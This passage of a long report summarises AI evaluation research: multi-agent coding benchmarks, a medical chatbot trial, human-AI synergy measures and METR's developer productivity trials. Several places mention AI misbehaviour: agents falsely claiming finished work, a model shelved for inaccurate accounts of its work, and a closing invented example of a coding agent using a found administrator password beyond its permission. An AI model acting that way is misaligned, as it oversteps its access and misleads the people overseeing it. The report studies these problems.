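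The same model solved 28 of the 47 tasks in a pair that used the researchers' own system, Relic. In Relic, agents that keep running into a problem can propose a rule, such as requiring another agent to review any change to a shared part of the program. Once the group approves the rule, Relic helps enforce it by changing which actions it favours and blocking work that fails the required checks. The lead of 28 over 26 could easily be luck, but the improvement from 13 to 28 is large, and it came without any change to the model.

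This is a test of what Dafoe and colleagues call institutions. In a separate experiment, Du and colleagues took rules that had come out of problems in earlier projects and gave them to new agents with no memory of those projects. The new agents passed 25% of the checks without the rules, 35% with the rules as text and 41% when the software also enforced them. The size of the added benefit from enforcement is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 15.6 percentage points.

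Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that the CooperBench researchers think the problem can be solved, but not through better prompts. They want developers to train models for cooperation, and they recommend ways to check that agents have kept their commitments. The Relic results support such checks more directly than they support training, since a pair of agents not trained to cooperate caught up with a single agent once the pair had enforceable rules.

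Du and colleagues also set aside 183 of the 652 CooperBench tasks as broken. If neither single agents nor pairs had passed any of those, GPT-5's success rates on the rest would be 67% alone and 39% as a pair. The gap would be 28 points instead of 20, though pairs would still succeed 42% less often than single agents. The broken tasks therefore may not undermine the main finding, but they make the original scores look too low.

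On the remaining 469 tasks, Relic solved 79%, compared with 59% for the best earlier system of equal partners and 74% for the best earlier system with a leader. Only the 47-task comparison holds the model constant, so it's better evidence about cooperation than these percentages.

A team can also beat a single agent if it has a larger budget. In Relic's main experiments, which involved longer software projects, a team of eight agents met 16% of the groups of requirements in full and a single agent met 8%, but the team used 13 times as many tokens. A company choosing between them would want to know what the single agent could do with the same budget.

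The strongest models from later in 2026 may cope better with larger teams. *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of planning for groups of simulated robots, found that average success fell from 49% with two agents to 43% with four. The success rates of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly steady, while those of weaker models fell more. Steady rates don't show that the gap has closed, because a model could do equally badly in teams of two and four. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also coordinated for days through a message board, but nobody knows how far one agent with the same resources would have got.

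Other researchers try to prevent agents from interfering with each other's work. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats this as a scheduling problem. It compares no coordination, warnings after a conflicting edit, and planning before the work begins. As in CooperBench, the score depends on an actual merge, because each agent's work may look correct until it is combined with the rest.

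### From agent partners to human partners

Khatua and colleagues propose that agents need the same abilities to cooperate with people as they do to cooperate with each other. If they're right, developers could cheaply make agents better at working with people by having them work with each other. CooperBench doesn't test this theory.

Some of these failures would plausibly also occur when agents work with people. An agent that ignores its partner's plan or claims to have done work it hasn't would frustrate a person too. The effect of the opening message may matter even more with a person, who usually speaks first. If o3 adopts another model's vague description of a maze, it may also follow a person's vague request without asking what they mean.

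The scores are less likely to carry over to work with people, because they depend heavily on the partner, and a person differs from an agent in more ways than one AI model differs from another. In the maze study, o3 did worse with weaker models than with a copy of itself, and two weaker models, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini, did better with copies of themselves than with each other. Copies of the same model also had 40% lower odds of a disagreement than pairs of different models.

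A model might work better with a person than with another agent, because developers train chat models on conversations with people. People can also ask to see their partner's work, which the CooperBench agents could not do. But people skim long messages, forget things and get tired. Khatua and colleagues contrast the agents with human teams in general, not with pairs of programmers who could not see each other's code, and such pairs might struggle too.

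A direct test would have several models do the same tasks with agents and with people. If the models that work best with agents also work best with people, evaluators could use agent partners to screen models before a more expensive study with people. If the rankings differ, a high CooperBench score would be useful mainly to someone who wants to run several agents at once.

### Ability profiles instead of one score

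A total score can hide what an agent is good at. This was a problem in the Melting Pot contest, where 23 teams entered agents that played simple games with unfamiliar partners and rivals. Some situations rewarded cooperation and others didn't. Unlike the agents in CooperBench, the entries included learned game strategies and hand-written rules.

*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimates each entry's level on seven abilities, including reciprocity, forgiveness and following conventions, from results in 51 game scenarios. The organisers had recorded which of these abilities each scenario required. If an entry does well overall but badly whenever a scenario calls for reciprocity, it probably lacks that ability.

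Let θ_j be the estimated chance that an entry has ability j, and let ρ be its base chance, which applies when a scenario doesn't require an ability. The factor for each ability is

λ_j = θ_j if the scenario requires ability j, and ρ if it doesn't

The predicted score is the product of all seven factors, so strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another. For example, a hypothetical entry might have ρ = 0.95 and values of 0.8 for reciprocity and 0.6 for teaching. Its predicted score would be 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.95⁵, or 37%, in a scenario that requires only these two abilities, and 0.95⁷, or 70%, in a scenario that requires none of the seven.

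The highest-scoring entries tended to have a high base chance, meaning they did well in scenarios that required none of these abilities. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. The contest's winner used hard-coded rules tailored to particular games. A developer who wanted a cooperative agent could therefore have chosen the wrong one by picking the winner.

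The scenarios limit what the profiles can reveal. Tešić and colleagues found that time pressure, choice of partner and ostracism always occurred together, and kept only time pressure in the model. An entry with a low value for time pressure may instead be bad at choosing partners, and the data cannot distinguish the two. The model also predicted some entries' scores poorly, so the researchers interpreted profiles only for those it predicted reasonably well. To get a more useful profile, designers would have to vary each demand separately, which takes many more scenarios than a contest with a single ranking.

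## A medical trial that tested people and chatbots together

Tests with agent partners and simulated customers are cheap, but they don't show how well an AI system works with real people. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of chatbots as medical advisers. The trial measured how well the chatbots did alone, how well people did without them, and how well the two did together.

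Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to a bleed on the brain, and agreed on the best next step for each. The options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed conditions that could explain the symptoms. The scenarios included irrelevant details of the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

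The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers. Participants chose a next step and named the conditions they considered relevant. Their answer on conditions was correct if it included at least one from the doctors' list. The researchers also gave the full text of the scenarios directly to the models.

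| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full text | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People with their usual sources | about 48% | about 43% |

The 48% is an estimate, because the article gives the control group's lead in naming conditions as an odds ratio of 1.76. If people with a chatbot succeeded 34.5% of the time, their odds of success were 0.345/0.655, or 0.53. The control group's odds are 1.76 times that, or 0.93, which corresponds to a success rate of 48%.

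### Augmentation and synergy

Let J be the success rate of people with a chatbot, H that of people without one and M that of the model alone. Two differences describe what the combination achieves:

augmentation = J − H

synergy = J − max(H, M)

Augmentation is how much better people do with the AI system than alone, and synergy is how much better the pair does than the better of the person alone and the AI system alone. For naming conditions, augmentation was about −14 percentage points (roughly −9 to −18, given the uncertainty in the odds ratio) and synergy was about −60. For choosing the next step, augmentation was close to zero and synergy was about −12. The next step matters more to a patient, because someone who reaches the right service can get a diagnosis there.

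The control group could use the internet, so the trial shows only that chatbots were no better than people's usual sources. It did not test whether chatbots are better than nothing. Its result is therefore consistent with the view of Robert Wachter, a doctor quoted in KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), who considers AI advice substantially better than nothing.

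M is also an unusual baseline because the models alone received a case written by doctors, which no patient at home can supply. The −60 points show how much of the model's knowledge did not reach the people who needed it. They are not a reason to remove the person, because a chatbot has nothing to diagnose unless someone describes the symptoms.

Splitting the failures as in the earlier customer-service example shows where improvement is possible:

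| | Total failures | Model fails even alone | Lost when a person is involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a condition | 65.5% | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| Choosing the next step | 55.8% | 43.7% | 12.1% |

A model with more medical knowledge could hardly have improved the first result, but better judgement of urgency could have improved the second a lot. KIOS also reports a separate test, with no patient involved, in which chatbots treated 52% of emergencies as less serious than they were. OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect how people use ChatGPT.

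### When a pair beats both of its members

Earlier research had also found negative synergy. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 and found that, on average, people and AI systems together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The result depended strongly on which was better alone. Where people outperformed the AI system, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Whether the system explained its answers or stated its confidence made no significant difference.

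A short calculation shows why a strong model is hard to improve on. Suppose a person sees the model's answer and makes the final decision. The person keeps a share k of the model's correct answers and corrects a share c of its errors. Then

J = M·k + (1 − M)·c

The pair beats the model only if the person corrects more errors than they introduce:

(1 − M)·c > M·(1 − k)

If the model's accuracy (M) is 80% and the person keeps 95% of its correct answers (k), the person has to correct more than 20% of its errors for the pair to beat the model alone. If M rises to 95% and k stays the same, the person has to correct more than 95% of the errors. A better model can therefore turn synergy negative even if the person's judgement stays the same and the pair's results improve.

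*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) found synergy in three of seven medical studies, two on endoscopy and one on X-rays. In the other four, the AI system was more accurate than the unaided experts, but the experts did not correct its errors well enough. Doctors can also accept errors they would not have made alone. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions with help from a model, without a warning that some of its answers were wrong. Augmentation can be positive in such a study even though the physicians trust bad advice, so evaluators should report results separately for cases where the model is right and where it is wrong.

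### Where the correct answers were lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for conditions the chatbots had mentioned. The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full text, but in only about 69% of conversations with people. Participants included one in under 34.5% of their final answers. The rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points between the full-text test and the conversations, and by at least 34 more between the conversations and the final answers.

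The first loss occurs mainly because users leave out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message lacked details needed for a diagnosis. Seven of those 16 users added symptoms later, either unprompted or in reply to the model's questions. In a conversation about gallstones, the user didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

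Choosing among suggestions caused the larger loss. Chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34% of which were on the doctors' list. Participants' final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, 38.7% of which were on the list. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so people could hardly tell the good suggestions from the bad. A GP who worked on the trial says in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that participants sometimes failed to notice or remember a diagnosis the chatbot had mentioned.

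The trial doesn't establish why people named more relevant conditions with a search engine. NHS pages may have helped by listing symptoms that readers could compare with their own, including some they would not have thought to mention to a chatbot.

### Person, model or exchange

The transcripts show that both users and chatbots made mistakes. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot could answer. One user seems to have withheld information on purpose to test the chatbot's suggestions. The chatbots sometimes began with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the user gave more details. In two conversations, they focused too much on a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. One chatbot recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number to a user in Britain.

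Other failures are harder to attribute to either the user or the chatbot. Two users described the bleed on the brain to GPT-4o in similar words, both mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. According to Bean and colleagues, only the second user had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly.

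The first user left out a crucial detail, but a good doctor would have asked how the headache began. The other symptoms were also serious enough to make staying at home dangerous advice. An evaluator can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. They can add the missing word and run the model again several times to see whether the omission produced the bad advice. They can also give the original message to doctors to see whether they would have asked for the detail or sent the patient to hospital anyway.

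If a failure would have been prevented either by the user mentioning a detail or by the chatbot asking about it, the problem lies in the exchange between them, and which one to change is a practical choice. According to OpenAI, more than 40 million people consult ChatGPT about health every day, and teaching the model to ask one more question is easier than teaching all of them what to mention.

Thirty transcripts are enough to find such problems but not to measure how common they are. Nine of the 30 users never supplied the missing symptoms, which is compatible with a true share of 15% to 49%.

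### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. The models typically reached the 60% pass mark. In several cases, they scored above 80% on questions about a condition that fewer than 20% of their users identified. An exam question provides the necessary facts and a fixed list of answers, so a model can do well without asking a patient anything or explaining which of several possibilities is most urgent.

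Simulated patients looked more promising because they have to hold a conversation. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations with the same three models. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the best next step 57.3% of the time, both much more often than real people did.

The simulated patients were also too uniform. The researchers ran ten conversations for each pairing of a model with a scenario, and in 26 of the 30 pairings, the simulated patient chose the right next step either every time or never. Real people varied much more. Their success at naming conditions showed no relationship to that of the simulated patients, and their success at choosing next steps showed only a weak one. With ten scenarios per model, the trial could have missed a moderate relationship, but nobody could have used these simulations to predict which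 cases would go wrong.

The simulated patient's instructions partly explain this. It could see the whole scenario and was told to put the terms into everyday language without inventing symptoms. It didn't have to decide from memory which details to type, and it could reread every suggestion before answering.

Simulated users may be better substitutes for people if they are trained on real conversations. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, had people work with a chatbot on 396 exam questions in subjects such as mathematics and physics. The models' accuracy on their own again did not predict the accuracy of people using them. But after the researchers trained a simulated user on part of the data, the correlation between its results and those of real users rose by more than 20 points on questions outside the training data. Such a simulator could help a developer compare many versions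 of a product, though people would still have to check it whenever the model or the subject changed.

University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) quotes Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, who wants AI systems to undergo rigorous tests with diverse users, as new medicines do. A company could run a similar trial before releasing a model, since collecting the data for this one took only eight weeks and the participants cost about £3,000, at £2.25 each. The results took much longer to publish, appearing about 16 months after the last participant finished, when OpenAI had already retired the model tested.

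### Newer systems and agents

CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reports two other objections. Ethan Goh, who leads a medical AI research network at Stanford, points out that people may describe invented symptoms differently from their own. OpenAI, citing internal data, says its newer models are significantly better at answering health questions. That is plausible, but better answers don't help much if the user leaves out an important symptom or ignores the right suggestion.

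*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy for missing information on people with real symptoms. Google researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a chatbot. One let the user lead the conversation. The other four drew out more information, either with standard questions from medical training or with questions the model chose. Accuracy was on average about 28% higher with these interviews, and the two kinds of questions worked about equally well.

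The researchers counted the chatbot as accurate if its five best guesses included the diagnosis that a participant reported getting from a clinician. On a subset of 517 cases, the chatbot's odds of success were 2.56 times those of doctors who read the same conversations. The doctors could not ask questions of their own, so the comparison is weak evidence about ordinary consultations.

*SymptomAI* is good evidence that a chatbot should lead the interview. It addresses only the first of the two losses in the Oxford trial, because the researchers scored the chatbot's list, not what the participants concluded from it. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show that people do better with one than on their own.

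Two other studies have the same gap. In *MentalHospital* (2026), a virtual psychiatric clinic, human experts scored 4.25 for professional interviewing and the best models scored 3.72, although the models did better on diagnostic rigour. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation for preset safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six. With no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate could still be up to 3%, and this study had no comparison group either.

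The three chatbots in the Oxford trial were not agents, since they gave advice and left the user to decide and act. An agent with access to medical records could look up some of the facts that a patient forgets. It could also book the appointment, so the patient would no longer have to pick the right suggestion out of a conversation. But the patient would then have less chance to catch a mistake. In the trial, one user noticed that Llama 3 had misunderstood the symptoms of a kidney stone and steered it to the correct conclusion.

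The percentages from 2024 are therefore weak evidence about agents in 2026. The design is still useful, because an agent also depends on what its user tells it, and the user has to judge the result. An evaluator can test the agent alone with a complete brief, people with their usual tools, and people with the agent. The evaluator can then record where correct information is lost.

### Measuring a person's skill at working with AI

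The result of a test of people and chatbots together depends on who takes part. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) used data on 667 people who did reasoning tasks with and without a chatbot to separate skill at working with AI from skill at solving problems alone.

They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of tasks together. This prevents an easy set of questions from making someone look able. In a simplified version, with θ for a person's ability alone, κ for their ability with AI and b for the difficulty of a task, the chances of success are

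P(alone) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

P(with AI) = 1/(1 + exp(−(κ − b)))

Suppose two people attempt a task with b = 0.5. Anna has θ = 1 and κ = 1.5, while Ben has θ = 0 and κ = 2. Alone, Anna succeeds 62% of the time and Ben 38%. With AI, Anna succeeds 73% of the time and Ben 82%. An employer who chose between them using a test taken without AI would pick the wrong person for work with AI.

In the real data, people who did better alone also did better with AI, but weaker solvers gained more from it. Riedl and Weidmann report that GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. They call these gains synergy, but they measure them against the person working alone, so the gains are augmentation in the sense used here.

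Synergy can be roughly estimated from scores in the company blog post *your smartest employees might be your worst ai collaborators* (2025), which reports 71% for GPT-4o alone, 39% for Llama alone and 78% for people with Llama. If all these numbers are on the same scale, people alone scored about 55% and people with GPT-4o about 84%. Synergy would then be about 23 points with Llama but only 13 with GPT-4o, because GPT-4o alone set a higher score to beat.

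These results look much better than those of the medical trial, probably because the tasks were different. A reasoning question usually contains everything needed to answer it, and the user can pass on the whole question. The medical participants had to select the relevant facts from a longer story. They were also compared with a control group that could use the NHS website.

Riedl and Weidmann found that theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and think, predicted how well people did with AI but not how well they did alone. Someone who realises that a chatbot has no way to detect their pain is more likely to say where it is. The quality of the AI's replies also varied with how much attention the same user paid to the AI's perspective from moment to moment.

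Fixed differences between people, such as education, are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. Effort might still explain it, because someone trying harder may both consider the AI's perspective and write a more complete request. To test whether the skill can be taught, researchers could train a randomly chosen half of the participants to ask themselves what the chatbot doesn't know, then compare both groups on new tasks.

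## METR's trials of software developers working with AI

METR studied experts doing their usual work, whereas the medical trial tested members of the public on a subject they knew little about. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 programmers worked with and without AI tools between February and June 2025. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. That result applies to the tools of early 2025, and METR thinks newer tools do speed such developers up, but it has struggled to measure by how much.

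### Real tasks, assigned at random

The developers worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. They split tasks that would take more than two hours. For each task, the researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited generative AI. When it was allowed, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

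Several earlier studies had measured output in lines of code or submitted changes, which AI can increase without getting more work done. Becker and colleagues avoided this by defining the tasks first and measuring how long they took. Developers reported their own working time, including any corrections they made after another programmer's review. On the tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% according to the recordings and 24% according to the developers' reports.

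The main estimate comes from the equation

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F

where T is the time taken, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the forecast time without AI. The change in time due to AI is exp(β) − 1. The forecast corrects for differences in difficulty, which mattered here. The raw average was 34% longer with AI, partly because slightly harder tasks had landed in that condition by chance.

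The confidence interval for the 19% slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the trial is strong evidence against the large time savings people expected but gives only a rough estimate of the slowdown's size.

### What the developers believed

Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result.

| | Change in time with AI | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
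|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

The outside experts had to guess from a description of the trial, but the developers had used the tools themselves and were still wrong by about 40 percentage points. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, but they misjudged the tools' effect.

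The slowdown reflects the developers' judgment as well as the tools, because developers in the AI condition were free to work without AI. A developer who noticed that AI was slowing them down could have gone back to working by hand and lost very little time. Augmentation, the gain over working alone, was negative partly because the developers didn't notice the slowdown.

Some developers may have accepted working more slowly with AI because it was easier. A few said that it took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. A preference for easier work could make their choice to use AI reasonable, but it doesn't explain why they thought they were faster.

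### When delegating saves time

A simple model shows how misjudging a tool leads to bad delegation. Let t be the time a developer needs alone, d the time spent prompting the AI, waiting and checking its work, and q the chance that the work is usable. If it isn't, the developer does the task by hand. The average time with AI is then

d + (1 − q)·t

which is less than t only if q > d/t. For a 60-minute task with 20 minutes of prompting and checking, q has to exceed one third. A developer who thinks q is 60% expects to finish in 44 minutes. If q is really 25%, the average is 65 minutes, and the developer would have done better alone. Someone who underestimates q makes the opposite mistake and does by hand what the AI could have done.

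Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Two of these concern the codebases, and both lower q. First, the projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and developers reported that AI did worse in large, complex code. Second, much of what the developers knew about the code was not written down. One explained that a particular line had to stay for an odd case of backward compatibility, and that the model had no information about this.

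Another cause was the tools' unreliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of the developers often had to make major changes to AI-written code. In the recordings, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it.

The last two causes are that the developers were too optimistic about AI and very familiar with their projects. Familiarity reduces t, so there is less time to save. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of task the developers knew best. One developer who was new to a feature called Git hooks, by contrast, thought AI had saved three hours. In the model above, if the 60-minute task takes a newcomer 120 minutes, AI reduces the average to 110 minutes even with q at 25%.

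It is less clear whether practice with the tools would have helped. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but results didn't improve over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer with more experience than that was faster with AI. A second developer later reported over 100 hours of experience, and including that person's tasks reduced the apparent speed-up from about 25% to zero. Becker and colleagues warn that all these comparisons involve too few tasks to be conclusive.

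METR found little sign that outdated models, abandoned tasks or cheating explained the slowdown. Some developers said that taking part had led them to overuse AI, but those who reported using it normally were slowed by a similar amount.

### Why benchmark scores looked better

By August 2025, leading models were passing 70–75% of SWE-bench Verified, and METR had put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about an hour. To find out how these results fitted with the slowdown in the trial, METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which worked autonomously on 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects.

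The agent passed the project's tests in 38% of runs, roughly what its time horizon would suggest for tasks averaging 1.3 hours. The researchers reviewed 15 of its changes by hand, and none was ready to merge. Even the four that had passed the project's tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and most of the four had poor documentation or formatting. A benchmark that ran only the project's tests would have counted those four as successes.

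METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix an AI-written change. Doing the whole task without AI would take 78 minutes, so a developer could spend 36 minutes prompting, waiting and finding the faults before losing time. Unfinished work therefore reduces the benefit of AI but doesn't by itself imply a slowdown. The repair times are rough estimates by people who were not the projects' maintainers.

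The benchmark scores and the trial can both be right, because a benchmark measures whether an agent can make the code work, while the trial measured how long an expert took to produce a change that met the project's standards. METR has pointed out that converting a time horizon into a speed-up would require data on how long people spend prompting agents, waiting for them and checking their work. For some tasks, an agent is worth using only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time.

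### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and called them an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI.

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
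| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The new results were more favourable to AI, but both confidence intervals include zero. The results probably understate the benefit of AI. According to METR (2026), more developers refused to take part than before because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

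Among the developers who did take part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Random assignment can't correct for this, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit. Suppose AI saves a developer 10% on each of six one-hour tasks and 70% on each of four others. The average saving is 34%, but if the developer withholds those four, the measured saving will be only 10%.

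The first trial had some of this bias too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

Some developers in the second trial also failed to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This can undermine the random assignment, because if the hardest tasks disappear only from the group without AI, working by hand looks faster than it is. Measuring how long tasks took had also become harder, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

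METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models "cause material acceleration". This conclusion is reasonable but relies more on interviews and the likely direction of the bias than on the measured savings.

### Time saved, estimated from transcripts

Estimating time savings from transcripts is cheaper than running a trial, and nobody has to give up AI. METR (2026) tried this with 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, who had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in January. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work. To estimate the time actually spent, METR counted the ten-minute periods in which the person had typed at least one message. Dividing the first estimate by the second gave time savings factors from about 1.5 to 13.

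METR treats these factors as a soft upper bound on the real gain in productivity. The AI model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the 34 human estimates they were checked against, and most were too high. People also use agents for things they wouldn't otherwise bother to do. In one person's sample, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. If that work had no value, a savings factor of 4 would fall to about 2.

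The staff didn't spend their whole day with the agent either, so their overall speedup depends on whether it is calculated from the tasks they do now or those they did before AI. Suppose someone now codes with AI for four hours at four times the normal speed and spends another four in meetings. In 8 hours they do work that would have taken 20 without AI, a speedup of 2.5 times. But if their day before AI also had four hours of coding and four of meetings, that day's work would now take five hours, a speedup of only 1.6 times. METR (2026), in a post on task substitution, explains that the old mix of tasks would normally give a lower bound.

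The person with the highest factor ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one at a time. Running several agents may be very productive, or may mainly produce more low-value work. Epoch AI, a research organisation, similarly used AI judges to estimate the human effort behind the output of engineers working on Codex. It also treats the implied saving as an upper bound.

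Counting code is an even less direct way to measure productivity. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, but others at METR disagree.

METR's trials timed the developer and not the reviewer, so they could miss delays in review. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports on a study in which Fiona Chen and James Stratton found a 30% increase in code with AI but no significant increase in finished software. The average review took 10.5 days instead of 7, so review became the bottleneck. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes another study in which developers wrote much more code but didn't release as much new software.

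### Surveys and a trial in which everyone uses AI

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. Speed can increase more than value when, for example, a researcher uses AI to build a polished dashboard that the project hardly needs.

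METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more realistic, or it may have made them too cautious. Seven respondents claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more measures of value. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a research note from 30 November, describes a more recent pilot in which nobody had to work without AI. Participants were randomly given one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active human time to make the same program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

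Participants couldn't hold back tasks in this design, and those who dislike working without AI had no reason to refuse. However, the pilot doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast on this task as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them down as much as the tools did in 2025, Fable 5 would make them 1.5 times as fast. The pilot also covers only one task, with a result that is easy to measure, so the speed-up may be smaller in work that depends more on judgement.

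It remains unclear whether people have become better at judging when AI helps them. In May 2026, METR knew of no study besides the 2025 trial that had compared developers' beliefs with measured results for the same people and the same outcome. Researchers could add this comparison to the fixed-task design by asking participants to estimate their progress with each model before showing them the results.

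## Testing to restrict a system compared with testing to find gaps in cooperation

AISI's cyber ranges and METR's developer trials both tested systems that write and run code, but with very different designs. AISI gave its agents every advantage because it wanted to know how far an attacker could get. METR studied developers' ordinary work to find out whether AI saved them time. The table compares the two aims more generally.

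| Design choice | Evaluation for restriction | Evaluation for cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Could the system do serious harm, and would it? | What keeps this person and this system from doing better together? |
| Subject of the test | The agent, sometimes with a person playing the attacker | The person, the agent and the pair |
| Performance of interest | The most an attacker could get from it, or its conduct under temptation | Typical results in ordinary work |
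| Assumed user | Determined, perhaps hostile, able to get round refusals | Well-meaning, busy and of ordinary skill |
| Worse error | Missing a real danger | Reporting a benefit that doesn't exist, or blaming the wrong side |
| Meaning of a low score | Reassuring only if the evaluators tried hard to raise it | A gap to investigate |
| Who has to change | The developer adds safeguards, and users may lose functions | The model, the interface, the user or the organisation |

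### Why the designs differ

Suppose ten people try to get a system to do something difficult and one succeeds. If the task is harmful, the one success matters more than the 10% average, because attackers can copy the method. But an employer who wants people to use the system for a useful task cares about the nine who failed, and is interested in the tenth mainly because that person could teach them.

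The statistics an evaluator needs depend on which error is worse. As the cost-of-error formula showed for GPT-6 Astra, even a small chance of danger can justify a restriction. However, an ordinary significance test assumes that AI makes no difference unless there is strong evidence that it does. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends an especially strict significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims. That protects a company from buying a tool that doesn't help, but it would also make a dangerous effect easier to miss. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a given effect at the usual 0.05 level has only about a 50% chance at 0.005. An evaluator deciding whether to restrict a system should instead ask for evidence that the effect is below some limit. The guidelines also recommend reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals,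 which suits both aims.

When a test shows that a person and an AI system work badly together, training the person is a possible remedy. This remedy isn't available when the aim is to restrict a system, because nobody can rely on attackers to take a course. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a short workshop improved how students managed their use of a chatbot in a science task. The evidence is weak, because the researchers didn't assign students at random and tested them only two days later.

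The two kinds of testing overlap most in tests of conduct. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of its own work, which makes an agent harder to control and harder to work with.

### One coding agent, tested both ways

In an invented example, a developer asks an agent to repair a nightly job that exports sales data. The agent finds that the job's password has expired. It asks whether it may finish the repair with existing access, and the busy developer agrees. The agent then uses an administrator's password it found in an old settings file, gets the export running, and reports that the job works.

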